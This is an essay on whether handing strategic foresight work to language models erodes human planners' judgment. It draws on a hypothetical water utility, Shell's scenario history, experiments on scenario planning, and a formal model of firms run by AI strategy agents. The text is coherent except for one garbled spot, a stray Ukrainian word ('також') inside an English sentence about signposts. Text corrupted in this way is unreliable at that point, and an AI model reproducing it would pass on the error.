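# Does Delegating Strategic Foresight to Language Models Erode Human Judgment?

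## Strategic foresight and what a language model takes over

Strategic foresight is the organized exploration of several possible futures in order to make better decisions now. Governments, companies and public utilities use it for choices whose results arrive decades later, such as where to store water or which power plants to close. It differs from forecasting, where most models project past trends forward. GO-Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual from the British government's science office, notes that these models rest on a fixed view of how the system operates, which makes them less reliable over longer periods. People who do foresight instead write scenarios, which are coherent accounts of how the future could unfold. Planners use several scenarios side by side and don't present them as predictions. Colorado's Water Plan, in *Scenario Planning and Developing an Adaptive Water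 Strategy*, similarly contrasts scenario planning with "predict-and-plan", the more traditional approach of working out the most probable future and building for it.

Organizations now give parts of this work to language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025) reports that two-thirds of the 167 experts who answered its survey already use AI in their work. This practice conflicts with an old belief among planners, which the oil company Shell helped spread, that the scenarios matter less than what people learn while writing them. Writing scenarios is supposed to build foresight judgment, the ability to notice what could change, weigh how likely and important it is, and decide what to do about it. An organization that receives finished scenarios might never build that judgment, or might lose what it had.

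### A water utility plans for 2045

A hypothetical water utility supplies 600,000 people from one river and one reservoir. A team of ten engineers, planners and finance staff has to propose a plan for 2045, and an elected board will vote on it. The team follows the eight-step method in the Water Utility Climate Alliance's white paper *Decision Support Planning Methods*, condensed here to six steps.

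The team starts by settling on a question, "How can the utility supply its customers through 2045 at rates they can pay?" "Should we enlarge the reservoir?" would be too narrow because it admits only one kind of answer, and "What will the region look like in 2045?" would be too broad to finish answering. Real utilities use similar questions. Denver Water's *Integrated Resource Plan 2075 Request for Proposals* (2024) opens with the question of how the utility can best prepare its system to keep achieving its mission through 2075 and beyond.

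The next step is scanning for signals, the early signs of change. GO-Science suggests that each scanner write one short page a week about an item, explaining what it is, how it relates to the question and why it seems important. Ten people doing this for six weeks produce sixty pages. At the utility, the pages cover earlier snowmelt, upstream farmers who want to sell water rights, a food company looking for a site, and a neighboring town where voters rejected a rate increase.

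The team then sorts what it found by importance and by certainty. Aging pipes are important and certain, so they go straight onto the list of things to fix. The team builds scenarios from the matters that are both important and uncertain, called critical uncertainties. It can keep only a few, because if each has two extreme outcomes, *n* of them produce 2ⁿ scenarios, so two give four and ten give 1,024. The Water Utility Climate Alliance describes keeping two as the usual practice. The choice of which two to keep shapes everything that follows. Our team picks river flow and demand growth, and leaves out customers' willingness to pay, which the white paper uses as an example of an axis.

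Today the system can deliver 100 million cubic meters a year and customers use 80. Crossing the two uncertainties gives four futures, in millions of cubic meters a year:

| | Demand stays at 80 | Demand grows to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| System still delivers 100 | *Slack*: 20 to spare | *Boom*: nothing to spare |
| System delivers only 75 | *Lean*: 5 short | *Squeeze*: 25 short |

Filling in the grid takes an afternoon. Writing the scenarios takes longer because each needs a believable account of how the region got there, and the white paper advises dropping any scenario for which nobody can write one. Writing that account can reveal effects the planners didn't expect. In the white paper's example, a dry city decides to stop spreading outward, and water use falls at first as housing replaces lawns. Past a certain density, water use rises again and the utility needs new supply. A planner who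 had assumed that compact growth saves water would have to revise a mental model, a working picture of how part of the world behaves.

The team then tests its strategies against the four futures. Repairing leaks and promoting conservation would save 10 in every future. A plant that recycles wastewater would add 20. Enlarging the reservoir, which the board has favored for years, would add 15 if the river holds up but only 5 if it shrinks, because there would be less water to store. In *Squeeze*, where the shortage is worst, leak repair, conservation and the larger reservoir would together cover only 15 of the missing 25. Leak repair, conservation and recycling would cover all of it.

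The utility then decides what to do. Leak repair helps in three of the four futures and does no harm in the other, so it starts at once. The utility buys land for the recycling plant but doesn't build yet. It також names signposts, which are measurable conditions that would trigger construction, such as five years of flow below a set level. Denver Water uses triggers the same way, to put off investment until the last responsible time. In practice, teams return to earlier steps as they work. *Futures and Foresight*, a guide from the OECD's public-sector innovation observatory (OPSI), describes the parts of foresight as constantly informing one another.

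### Three degrees of delegation

Utilities delegated foresight work long before language models existed. Denver Water, for example, sought a consultant to provide technical support and project management and to help develop and analyze options, while its own staff kept most of the modeling. A ready-made scenario is one that its user did not help write, whether a consultant, a planning department or a language model produced it. Language models make such scenarios easy to produce, and they can take over anything from a single task to the whole exercise. The World Economic Forum sorts current practice into three levels, and the three degrees below are adapted from them.

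At the lowest degree, the model gathers material. It goes through several thousand documents overnight and returns sixty summaries grouped by theme. The ten scanners no longer read the documents, so nobody on the team decides that some odd item deserves a page. They also don't write the line on why it matters unless the team leader insists. GO-Science tells scanners to err on the side of including ideas that seem irrelevant at first, but a team that sees only the summaries cannot know which of those ideas the model dropped. People still rank the uncertainties and do everything after that. Most of the experts in the survey work at about this level, where the World Economic Forum puts the gain in speed at 10 to 15 percent.

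At the middle degree, the ten write their four scenarios and then ask the model for objections. One objection is that upstream farmers would probably sell water rights long before the shortage in *Squeeze* reached 25. Another is that the grid treats supply and demand as independent, when a dry decade might itself keep newcomers away. People no longer look for the flaws in their own work or rely on a colleague who is willing to be unpopular. They do have to judge each objection and rewrite, so this degree may well add thinking on balance. The effect depends heavily on whether the team drafts first. The World Economic Forum's term "creative sparring partner" covers both stress-testing human drafts and suggesting scenarios from uploaded data, but a team that asks for suggestions before drafting anything has already handed over part of the writing.

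At the highest degree, the model writes the scenarios and the plan. Staff enter the question, the flow records and the budget, and receive four narratives, a table of shortages, a ranked list of projects and a set of signposts. They no longer choose which uncertainties matter or work out how one event leads to another. Nor do they run into the awkward result about the reservoir while doing the sums. They still learn of it, as a sentence in a long document. Reading, questioning and approving are what is left to them. (The survey's own top level, which is very rare, is broader than this: it means custom tools throughout the process, and a team could have those and still write its own scenarios.)

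Pérez-Ortiz (2024) argues in *From Prediction to Foresight* that AI should complement policymakers' judgment, not replace it, and most practitioners would agree. But a person signs off on the plan at all three degrees, so a team at any of them could claim to follow this principle. It therefore gives little guidance on which parts of the work people should keep.

### Three claims inside one worry

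The worry about delegation bundles together three claims:

1. The learning claim: doing foresight work teaches people something that reading the results does not.
2. The displacement claim: delegating the work removes that learning, or lets skill that people already have decay.
3. The harm claim: the loss makes later decisions worse, or weakens the oversight of plans that a model wrote.

The learning, displacement and harm claims need different evidence. To test the learning claim, the utility could have half its managers write scenarios and the other half read them, then give everyone the same unfamiliar planning problem. This test doesn't require AI. Testing the displacement claim requires comparing people who worked with a model to people who did not, with the model switched off during the test. To test the harm claim, somebody has to look at actual decisions, or plant errors in a plan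 and count how many the staff catch.

Any of the three claims could be false while the others hold. Scenario workshops may be memorable without affecting anyone's judgment, in which case delegating them takes no learning away. Or the learning may be real and survive delegation, because a team that saves weeks of reading uses them to test strategies, which is roughly the benefit practitioners hope for. The harm claim could also fail if the model's plans are good enough to outweigh weaker human judgment, or if staff retain enough judgment to catch the errors that matter. The full worry is justified only if all three claims hold, and people often present evidence for one as evidence for another. A finding that doctors lose a skill after working with AI supports displacement in medicine, but it doesn't show whether writing scenarios ever taught a water planner anything.

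### Offloading, complacency, bias and deskilling

Four terms recur in this debate, and they describe different things.

Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head to reduce the mental work a task requires. The review *Cognitive Offloading* (2016) gives the examples of tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) argue in *Designing Against Deskilling* that offloading is not harmful in itself and that its effect on skill depends on what a person hands over. Someone who asks for a hint still practices the task, while someone who asks for the complete answer skips most of the practice. At the utility, planners can let a spreadsheet add up water volumes without losing any skill they need, but letting a model choose the two critical uncertainties may weaken their judgment if they develop it by making that choice.

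Automation complacency means checking an automated system less closely than its error rate warrants. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a scale for measuring people's tendency toward it, reports that complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems. After finding nothing wrong in three model-written reports, for example, the utility's hydrologist spot-checks only two figures in the fourth. Automation bias refers to the errors people make when they follow a system's wrong advice (errors of commission) or miss a problem because the system did not flag it (errors of omission). The team makes an error of commission if it agrees with the model's recommendation of the reservoir despite having flow data that contradicts it, and an error of omission if nobody notices that the plan leaves out a pending court case over fish protection.

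Neither effect requires any loss of skill. The hydrologist could have found the mistake but did not look for it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental work, found both effects in novices and experts. It concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training or instructions do not prevent bias. So a utility could approve a bad plan even if its planners' judgment had not declined.

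Deskilling here means that a person loses a skill because a machine now does the work. In an older sense, it means that a task comes to require less skill. El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026) use the word both ways in *Deskilling dilemma*. When a utility buys better software, the task immediately requires less skill, but the staff are still as able as they were the day before.

### Less effort, skill never acquired, skill lost

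Deskilling is the loss of a skill a person once had, but people often use the word for two other effects as well, saving effort on a task and never learning the skill. The three differ in how long they last and whom they affect. Suppose a veteran planner asks a language model for a first draft one busy week. She thinks less about that draft, but next month she is as good a planner as ever. A recruit who joined last year has only ever edited the model's scenarios, so he never learned to write one. Their director has been deskilled, because he led two earlier planning rounds by hand, has delegated ever since, and can no longer do that work himself.

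Medical educators call the recruit's problem "never-skilling", where a competency that should have formed never does. In *AI as Teammate*, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from deskilling, where a skill declines through disuse. They add "mis-skilling", where someone acquires a flawed competency that passes for real learning, as when the recruit learns from the model to treat supply and demand as independent. Never-skilling can also affect experienced people. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* notes that an experienced clinician can lack the relevant knowledge for a particular kind of case, and a hydrologist with thirty years' experience may likewise not understand how a rate revolt starts.

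Both problems are more plausible in foresight than in daily work because foresight exercises are infrequent. Denver Water issued its first integrated plan in 1997, revised it in 2002, developed scenario planning between 2008 and 2011, began another round in 2018 and looked for a consultant for the next in 2024. With rounds five to seven years apart, delegating a single one can leave planners without hands-on practice for more than a decade. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) says that skills can decay from infrequent use as well as complete disuse, and warns that work done through AI can give a false impression of practice. A planner may feel that she has been through four rounds when she has written scenarios in only two. Some of this skill presumably fades between rounds even without AI, and a fair study would have to subtract that loss.

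### Why results with the model cannot show the loss

Suppose the utility's plans keep getting better after it adopts the model. It would be natural to conclude that its planners are fine. That does not follow, because an assisted result is a joint product. Let *h* be the score a planner would earn alone on some foresight task, and *m* the score the model would earn alone. If the planner always ends up with the better of the two, the assisted score is

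*A* = max(*h*, *m*).

With *m* at 80, a planner whose own ability falls from 60 to 30 scores 80 both times. In real collaboration, a skilled planner may raise the result above what the model could do alone, and *A* then depends somewhat on *h*. That dependence weakens as models improve, though, so assisted results become less informative about people's own ability while organizations are delegating more.

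Psychologists studied a version of this problem long before AI. In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) define learning as relatively permanent change that supports retention and transfer, and performance as the temporary fluctuations that can be measured during or right after practice. Learning can occur without showing in performance. In a 1930 experiment they describe, rats wandered a maze for ten days without a reward and seemed to learn little. When food appeared on the eleventh day, their errors soon dropped to about the level of rats that had been fed all along. Good performance during practice also often fails to turn into learning, and the conditions that produce the most errors in training are often those that teach the most. Learners tend to misread their performance as a guide to what they have learned, so asking planners whether they feel sharper will reveal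 little about what they have learned.

Researchers therefore need to measure performance without the model, and one test is not enough. If the recruit and the director both score 30 unassisted, those scores alone cannot show that the recruit never learned the skill and the director lost it. Detecting the loss requires the director's earlier score and the scores of comparable people who kept working without the model. Detecting a failure to learn requires a comparison with recruits who trained without it. Surveys taken at a single moment provide none of this evidence. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that existing surveys associate heavier AI use with weaker critical thinking but do not establish that anyone's skill declined. People who already found critical thinking hard may simply have used AI more often.

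If planners will always have the model, their unassisted scores matter little for much of the work. The scores matter more for checking what a plan leaves out, because that requires knowledge of the river and the customers that did not come from the plan. Asking the same model to check the plan again does not reliably provide that knowledge. A second model might, if its omissions differ from those of the first.

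## Whether doing scenario work changes judgment

Pierre Wack, who directed Shell's business environment division from 1971 to 1981, wrote the best-known inside account of the company's scenario planning. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) describes three rounds of scenario writing. Managers could not use the first, most did not act on the second, and the third reached them shortly before the 1973 oil crisis.

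### Three rounds of scenarios at Shell

In the late 1960s Shell used a planning system that looked six years ahead and assumed "more of the same". Longer-range studies then suggested that oil would soon switch from a buyers' market to a sellers' market. Wack, who was working for Shell in France, tried out scenarios there. He crossed two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the French government's policy on oil companies, in the same kind of grid that the water utility used. Wack found that the grid helped little with decisions, because combining obvious uncertainties led only to simplistic strategies that contradicted one another.

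The first company-wide scenarios had the same weakness. One kept the old plan's assumptions. In the others, oil-producing governments tripled their taxes, economic growth halved, or coal and nuclear power took business from oil. Each scenario was consistent, and together they covered a wide range, but top management could not base any decision on them. Wack blames the scenarios rather than managers' discomfort with uncertainty, since the same managers routinely risked millions of dollars on exploratory wells. When they drilled, they could reason from geological theory and similar sites, but the scenarios gave them nothing comparable to apply their judgment to.

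The planners got much more out of the exercise. As they studied how the uncertainties affected one another, they found that some questions that looked open had only one plausible answer. They worked out what each oil-producing country would want. Iran's reserves would start to shrink after about five years, so it would probably try to raise prices instead of output. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil but could not usefully spend the income from producing much more of it. No exporter had both large reserves and a large capacity to spend the income, so none had both the means and the motive to meet the demand Shell expected. Wack writes that the planners could not have developed the next scenarios without the ones that failed.

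Shell's planners presented the new set of scenarios in September 1972, including some designed to make the managers' optimism look implausible. In one, oil stayed plentiful only if three miracles happened together: enormous finds in every oil region, producers happy to deplete their reserves for money they couldn't use, and no war or accident that required spare capacity. Top management was impressed and extended scenario planning to the larger operating companies. Over the following months, though, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centers acted on the scenarios.

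Wack concluded that the planners should have tried to change decision-makers' mental models instead of trying to produce scenarios they would not be ashamed of later. For the 1973 round, they tied the scenarios to the concerns of each group of managers. For example, they told the refining and marketing side that it was about to become a low-growth industry. Wack argues that planners could discredit an old mental model, but managers had to build the new one themselves. The oil embargo began in October 1973, about two years before the planners had expected a disruption, and it convinced any managers who still had doubts.

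This history supports the learning claim for the planners, who wrote scenarios and by Wack's account learned a great deal. It is less useful for judging what managers miss by not writing scenarios, because Shell's managers did not write them in any of the three rounds. Between 1971 and 1973 the scenarios improved, and managers did more with them, because Shell asked its main refining and marketing companies to test their current strategies against several futures. If the 1973 scenarios changed how managers thought, they did so even though other people had written them.

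Arie de Geus, who headed Shell's group planning during a 38-year career (summarized in Dearlove's *Interview Arie de Geus*), turned this experience into a general argument in his 1988 article "Planning as Learning". *Planning*, a book chapter, quotes him as saying that the real purpose of planning is to change the mental model that decision makers "carry in their heads". By that standard, an accurate plan has largely failed if everyone who approved it thinks as they did before. De Geus also valued learning for commercial reasons. Arthur D. Little's *The Challenges of Profound Change* quotes him as calling managers' ability to learn faster than their competitors the only competitive advantage of the future company. *Learning as the Essence of Decision-Taking Processes*, on de Geus's website, recalls much scepticism among his colleagues at the time about whether the verb "to learn" applied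 to high-level decisions in a company like Shell.

De Geus's argument is about the people who decide, and they do not have to write anything themselves. A scenario written by a language model would meet his standard if it changed their mental models. His argument does rule out treating the finished document as the product.

### What Shell's account can prove

Wack ran the division whose value he describes and had reason to leave out its failures, so his admissions of failure are more believable than his claims of success. His article gives a plausible account of how scenarios might change minds, and it shows that good scenarios can leave managers unmoved. It cannot show what Shell would have done in 1973 without scenarios. Every oil company learned from the embargo that prices could jump, whether or not it employed scenario planners. Companies that wrote scenarios and were still surprised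 by events also have less reason to publish articles about the experience.

The wider literature has similar problems. *Learning Through Scenario Planning* (Balarezo, 2015), a doctoral thesis based on three years inside a biotechnology company, describes the field as dominated by practitioners' often biased accounts of their own work. Harvard Business Review (2013) cites a survey of 77 large companies as growing evidence that scenario planning is effective. The survey found that formal foresight improved a company's capacity to perceive change, respond to it and learn, but it covered companies that run foresight programs, so it cannot show how they would have done without them. Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001) linked scenario planning to faster growth and higher profits, but *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues,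 2014) points out that the cause may run the other way, with stronger companies more likely to take up scenario planning.

Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, argue that the field cannot keep relying on Shell's reputation and needs experiments. Many foresight scholars resist this because they regard scenario planning as a social process whose effects emerge from the whole, so a laboratory test of one part would miss them. Derbyshire and colleagues reply that doctors may expect a drug and social support to work best together, but still test each separately before testing the combination. The same reasoning would allow a researcher to test writing scenarios separately from reading them.

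They also say an experiment should draw its participants at random from the people it is meant to describe, so that its results generalize. It should then assign them at random to do the exercise or not, which lets researchers attribute a difference to the exercise. In their view, no experiment on scenario planning has done both. It would be hard for a company to send a random half of its executives through a scenario exercise and keep the other half from hearing about it.

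### Confidence and framing

When Phadnis and colleagues searched the literature, they found only three experiments on whether scenario planning affects managerial judgment, all of them with students. (These experiments, and the others in this section, did without AI, unlike more recent ones on foresight with ChatGPT.)

In a study published in 1993, the strategy researcher Paul Schoemaker asked MBA students to forecast strategic issues they had chosen themselves, such as a company's profit margin or market share, and to give a range around each forecast. They gave wider ranges after working with scenarios, which means they had become less confident. The study had no control group. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) used one and found the opposite. They asked psychology undergraduates to forecast matters such as world population and Chicago's murder rate five decades ahead. Those who used one or more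 scenarios were more confident than those who used none.

Authorship may explain this difference, which would support the learning claim, but two experiments cannot separate it from the other possible causes. Schoemaker's students worked on their own issues and presumably built their own scenarios, while Kuhn and Sniezek presented scenarios to theirs. Perhaps writing several futures makes people humble, while reading a well-told one makes them feel that they know what is coming. Balarezo mentions related evidence that scenario-like presentations can add to overconfidence. Phadnis and colleagues suggest instead that the control group or the students' familiarity with the topics might explain the conflict.

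Confidence is also hard to use as a measure of judgment. Suppose a planner at the water utility expects demand in 2045 to be between 85 and 95 million cubic meters, and after a workshop widens the range to between 75 and 105. Her judgment has improved if the first range was too narrow for what she knew, but if it was about right, the workshop has made her forecast less useful. We can only tell which by comparing forecasts with outcomes, and nobody can do that in time for forecasts decades ahead.

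Schoemaker suggested that scenarios work through the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a detailed combination of events more likely than one of those events alone. A story about drought, farm sales and a rate revolt can feel more probable than drought by itself, although it cannot be. On this theory, vivid stories make extreme outcomes seem possible, and people widen their ranges to include them. The fallacy would then correct ranges that had been too narrow. Derbyshire and colleagues tested the idea in a controlled experiment and did not find the effect. They also count the results of Phadnis and colleagues against it, arguing that both procedures included writing narratives. In Phadnis's workshops, however, the experts received finished narratives. If the effect depends on composing the story, those workshops were a poor test of it. Replying to critics, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues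 (2023) accept that Schoemaker had not directly tested his theory in 1993, and they ask readers to weigh the accumulated evidence instead of any single result.

Meissner and Wulf (2013) studied framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. They randomly assigned graduate management students to a full scenario process, a partial one or a control group. Scenario use reduced the bias, and participants rated their decisions as better. Random assignment makes the study stronger evidence of cause and effect than Schoemaker's. Less framing bias is also clearly an improvement, while the wider ranges Schoemaker found may not be. The higher ratings are weak evidence, since people who have just spent time on a structured exercise have reason to think well of the result. Derbyshire and colleagues add that students working on an artificial task may not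 resemble executives planning for their own company.

### Changing course

Experiments that record choices come closer to measuring what organizations want from foresight. In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, Healey and Hodgkinson (2024) used a multi-round business simulation in which players had to abandon their old strategy to succeed. Players who had imagined different futures for their industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, which made them more likely to switch to the winning one. The exercise helped less when players had done very well with the old strategy.

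That limit matters because successful organizations may most need their assumptions shaken. Derbyshire and colleagues describe a study by Audia, Locke and Smith (2000) that combined company archives with a randomized experiment and found that past success blinded managers to the need for change. Wack noticed the same difficulty at Shell, where managers with a long record of good decisions might see nothing relevant to them in a scenario.

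Scenarios can also affect the choices of people who receive them without helping to build them. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked participants to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery. All participants explored the options with a software tool, which presented the uncertainties to some as scenarios and to others as forecasts. The two groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group was more likely to choose robust strategies, meaning those that performed well across the full range of uncertainties. In the utility's case, this would be like choosing the recycling plant over the larger reservoir. Participants made their choices with the tool in front of them, so the better choices may reflect a better display rather than a lasting change in judgment.

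### The freight experiments

Phadnis and colleagues wanted evidence from people who do long-range planning for a living. They held workshops at three agencies, using four scenarios their project had prepared for freight transport in the United States. The participants included transport executives, owners of haulage firms and government planners. The agencies had to consider real investments over a 30-year horizon, such as highways, rail lines and ports.

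Each expert first answered a questionnaire on whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. The researchers then assigned the experts to scenarios at random, while balancing the types of organization they came from, and sent each a brochure. At the workshop, each scenario's group watched a video about it and discussed what it implied for the region. Each expert divided 100 points among the investments according to how useful they would be in that future, and vetoed between one and three as wasteful. They showed their votes by placing poker chips on a shared sheet, then answered the questionnaire again. After lunch, the groups presented their results to one another, discussed which investments did well in every scenario, and answered the questionnaire a third time.

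The first two workshops measured confidence. Between the first and last questionnaires, 55 percent of 343 judgments changed in the first workshop, at a state transportation department, and 70 percent of 285 changed in the second, at an ocean port. Average confidence at the port barely changed, from 0.811 to 0.814 on a scale where 1 means certainty, and the spread of confidence levels at the state department did not change significantly either. So experts revised many individual judgments without becoming more or less sure overall.

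The workshops had no control group, and busy people who answer the same questions twice within a week will change some answers anyway, so the percentages of changed answers are weaker evidence than they seem. The direction of the changes is better evidence, because random changes would not follow the scenarios. At the port, after the experts had worked with a single scenario, 63 percent of changed judgments about investments useful in that scenario became more favorable, compared with 47 percent of changed judgments overall. For investments wasteful in that scenario, 69 percent became less favorable, compared with 53 percent overall.

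The experiment can't show how much the scenario contributed beyond the group's opinion. The researchers classified investments as useful or wasteful by the group's votes, which the experts had cast shortly before answering the questionnaire. Someone who has just put a pile of chips on a rail line in front of colleagues may recommend it afterwards to stay consistent, or because the discussion that the scenario started was persuasive.

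Experts who began with complete certainty changed their minds least. At the port they revised 37 percent of their judgments after using one scenario, compared with 71 percent across all experts. Part of this gap may be an artifact, because a person who is already certain cannot become more certain.

In the third workshop, at a federal transportation agency, 27 experts chose among four ways of investing in each of 13 types of infrastructure. The options ranged from committing to specific projects, the least flexible, to setting aside funds without naming projects, the most flexible. The experts chose the least flexible option in 65 percent of cases before the workshop and 50 percent afterwards. Support for the second most flexible option rose from 12 to 23 percent. These changes fit what scenario planning is supposed to teach. However, the questionnaire showed which options were more flexible,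 and after a day of comparing futures, the experts could have guessed which answer was expected.

### Who wrote the scenarios

| Study | Who wrote the scenarios | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Schoemaker, 1993 | Presumably the students | None |
| Kuhn and Sniezek, 1996 | The researchers | Students without scenarios |
| Meissner and Wulf, 2013 | Presumably the students, at least in the full process | Students in a control group |
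| Healey and Hodgkinson | The players imagined the futures | Players who did not |
| Gong and colleagues | The researchers | People who saw forecasts |
| Phadnis and colleagues | The research project | None |

These studies show that reading scenarios can be enough to change what people recommend or choose. The freight experts and the fishery participants had no part in writing their scenarios, so the strongest version of the learning claim, that only people who write scenarios learn from them, looks wrong. The studies don't test the weaker version, that writers learn more than readers, because none of them compares people who wrote scenarios with people who read the same ones.

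The experiments also provide little evidence about foresight judgment in the full sense. In the freight workshops, the experts answered the final questionnaire on the same day, about investments they had just discussed. Nobody tested them on an unfamiliar problem months later. Phadnis and colleagues describe how long the effect lasts as an open question.

In *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style* (Bodin, Chermack and Coons, 2016), participants and researchers shared the work of building scenarios. Staff at ten American organizations listed the uncertainties in their industry, ranked them, chose two for a grid and named the four resulting futures. The researchers then wrote the scenarios. Participants criticized the drafts for plausibility and used the revised versions to weigh real decisions. An organization could divide the work with a language model in the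 same way. The 170 participants rated their own decision-making on a five-point scale before and after. Their average for intuitive decisions rose from 2.91 to 4.02, and their average for rational decisions fell from 3.78 to 2.71. Among 44 people who did not take part, both averages changed little.

Bodin and colleagues welcome this as a shift toward more creative thinking. But the questionnaire's items for the rational style include one about double-checking sources before deciding and another about careful thought. A planner who agrees less with those statements after a workshop does not necessarily have better judgment. The people in the comparison group volunteered for it and started with a much lower rational score of 2.97, so the two groups may have differed in other ways from the start.

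People can also write scenarios without learning from them. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a study by González and Heracleous of NASA's Johnson Space Center, which draws on one researcher's three decades inside NASA. In 2005 a new director asked for a 20-year strategy, and a hand-picked team from outside the leadership took commercial spaceflight seriously in the three scenarios it wrote. At a retreat in 2006 the leaders rejected these scenarios and wrote their own, which reinforced what they already believed. Yet the leaders seem to have learned more from the scenarios they rejected than from the ones they wrote. One rejected scenario had the center linking NASA with commercial and international partners, and over the following years the center formed such partnerships and created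 the post of chief technologist.

Taking part in scenario work does not guarantee change. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* compares a successful exercise with one that failed, and suggests that interviews beforehand can show how receptive an organization will be. Managers who put off a hard choice, pass responsibility to others or keep defending a failing strategy may attend every workshop without reconsidering anything. *How To Make Scenario Planning Stick* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2026) similarly concludes, from a practitioner's perspective, that scenario planning is seldom enough without habits such as monitoring outside change.

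### What memory research can add

The best-known reason to expect authors to learn more is the generation effect, a finding from memory research that people remember material better when they produce it themselves. In experiments that Slamecka and Graf published in 1978, participants either read a pair of words, such as "rapid" and "fast", or saw "rapid" with the letter "f" and supplied the second word. They later remembered the words they had supplied better than the words they had only read.

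If this carries over to scenarios, the planner who worked out how the region arrived at *Squeeze* should remember the chain of events better than a board member who read about it. That would help her recognize a signpost that appears three years later. But a word list is much simpler than a regional water plan, and remembering a scenario is different from judging well. A planner may remember her own scenario so vividly that she sees signs of it everywhere and misses evidence that a different future is developing.

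The generation effect applies to whatever a person has to produce, so it can also apply to people reading a document someone else wrote. The freight experts read a finished scenario, but then had to work out what it meant for their region, allocate their points and give reasons. Wack wanted something similar from Shell's managers when he left them to build the new mental model. By this reasoning, an organization would lose most if its staff received the scenarios together with the implications and recommendations, because they would have nothing left to work out.

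Comparing people who write scenarios with people who read them would not be enough, because writing takes longer and any advantage might come from the extra hours. A fairer test would have the readers use the time they save to test strategies against the scenarios, and would add a third group that reads only a finished analysis. If the readers who tested strategies did as well as the writers, delegating the writing would do little harm to people's judgment.

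### Planning staffs and consultants

In companies that already left foresight to planning staffs and consultants, executives have mostly read scenarios rather than written them. Critics of corporate planning complained about this decades ago. *Rethinking Strategic Planning* lists common pitfalls that include failing to involve line managers and assuming that planning is separate from the rest of management. An executive who used to read the planning department's scenarios and now reads a model's has lost little, provided that the scenarios are as good and people still discuss them.

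Some evidence suggests that people benefit from scenarios they bought. For a master's thesis, Valonen interviewed executives at Finnish companies that had joined an outside firm's scenario project. Most thought it had improved their company's preparedness. They valued the shared vocabulary and the workshop trips. These are a few people's opinions of something their employers had paid for, but they suggest that part of the benefit came from the meetings. Wade and colleagues, who studied climate scenarios at 24 large Australian companies (a study Chermack and colleagues also summarize), are more worried, arguing that companies that rely on consultants for this work may lose opportunities to learn. However, they examined public reports, which can show how little a company explains about its scenarios but not what its staff learned.

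Planners have more to lose from delegation than executives. At Shell, the planners found out why the 1971 scenarios had failed, wrote better ones and could argue for them in person. If a model had written the first set, managers would still have had no use for it, and someone would have had to work out why. A model can produce a second version within minutes, but the person asking for it must know what was wrong with the first. Wack's planners knew because they had struggled with the material and then watched managers react to it. When a consultant writes the scenarios, someone still has that knowledge, but they work elsewhere and the client may have to pay to get it back.

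Good consultants also drew on what managers already knew. *Strategy Reviews as Learning*, on Arie de Geus's website, describes how they prepared for a management team's strategy review. Two interviewers spoke privately with each team member, and also with people at other levels of the company and sometimes with customers and suppliers, usually 15 to 25 people in all. They aimed to capture each manager's mental model and then help the team form a shared one. The managers had to explain how they thought their business worked, which is productive effort even for someone who never writes a scenario. A language model could also conduct such interviews, at a lower cost, but it will not do so if staff simply upload documents and ask for four scenarios.

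Language models could also help by reducing the work that scenarios require. Wack's team in France found that describing four scenarios in as much detail as a normal plan would almost quadruple its workload. Shell later built flexible simulation models and relied on specialists who could quickly assess each alternative. With a language model, managers could test a strategy against a new scenario during a meeting.

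But the low cost also lets the people who used to write scenarios delegate the work. Staffs and consultants were expensive, but they wrote the scenarios themselves. Now both the planning department and the consultant can delegate their share to a model. At the water utility, the board members have always been readers, so little changes for them if a model writes the next set of scenarios. The ten people on the planning team would go from writing scenarios to reading them. The experiments on scenario planning don't measure how that change would affect their judgment.

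## Theories and formal models of organizations that delegate strategy

Theories of organizations predict several things that could go wrong when AI takes over planners' work. These predictions can be tested against evidence, and one describes a loss that would occur even if everyone's judgment stayed as good as before. But none of the theories measures anyone's skill, so they cannot establish whether the water utility's planners would become less able.

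### Learning only from what the firm tries

Neshenko and Ryall (2026), in *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, model a market in which every firm follows whatever strategy its own AI agent recommends. They know of no AI system that companies use this way today. They ask whether firms that did so would keep finding new strategies.

The agents choose among business models, which are sets of activities plus the resources that support them, such as selling at low prices through large stores supplied by a network of warehouses. Each agent has a catalog of every business model it could assemble from its data. The catalog is finite but may hold trillions of entries, including many that no firm has ever used. The agent also has a list of outcomes it can record, such as market share or cash flow, and a set of competing theories about which choices lead to which outcomes. Every theory starts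 with a probability above zero, and one of them is true.

Each period, the agent goes through four steps:

1. It uses the latest results to update the probability of each theory by Bayes' rule.
2. It forecasts the profit from every business model in the catalog over a fixed number of future periods, giving later profits less weight.
3. It selects the business model with the highest forecast, and the firm adopts it.
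4. It records the outcome.

The agent sees results only for the business model the firm used. Those results soon correct a wrong forecast for it, but a wrong forecast for a business model the firm never uses can last forever.

Neshenko and Ryall prove that such a market reaches an approximate self-confirming equilibrium after some finite time. In this equilibrium, each agent makes the best choice according to its own forecasts, and those forecasts are within a small margin, ε, of the true probabilities for everything that follows from what the firms actually do. Forecasts for business models that nobody uses need not be accurate. The proof uses a 1995 result by Kalai and Lehrer to show that updating eventually brings the forecasts into line with experience, because the agents give the true theory some probability at the start. The firm's records then show accurate predictions year after year,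 even if a better option went untried.

Such a firm may still look innovative, since its business model might include a research department that launches a new product every year. But adoptions of new business models become rare long before the catalog runs out.

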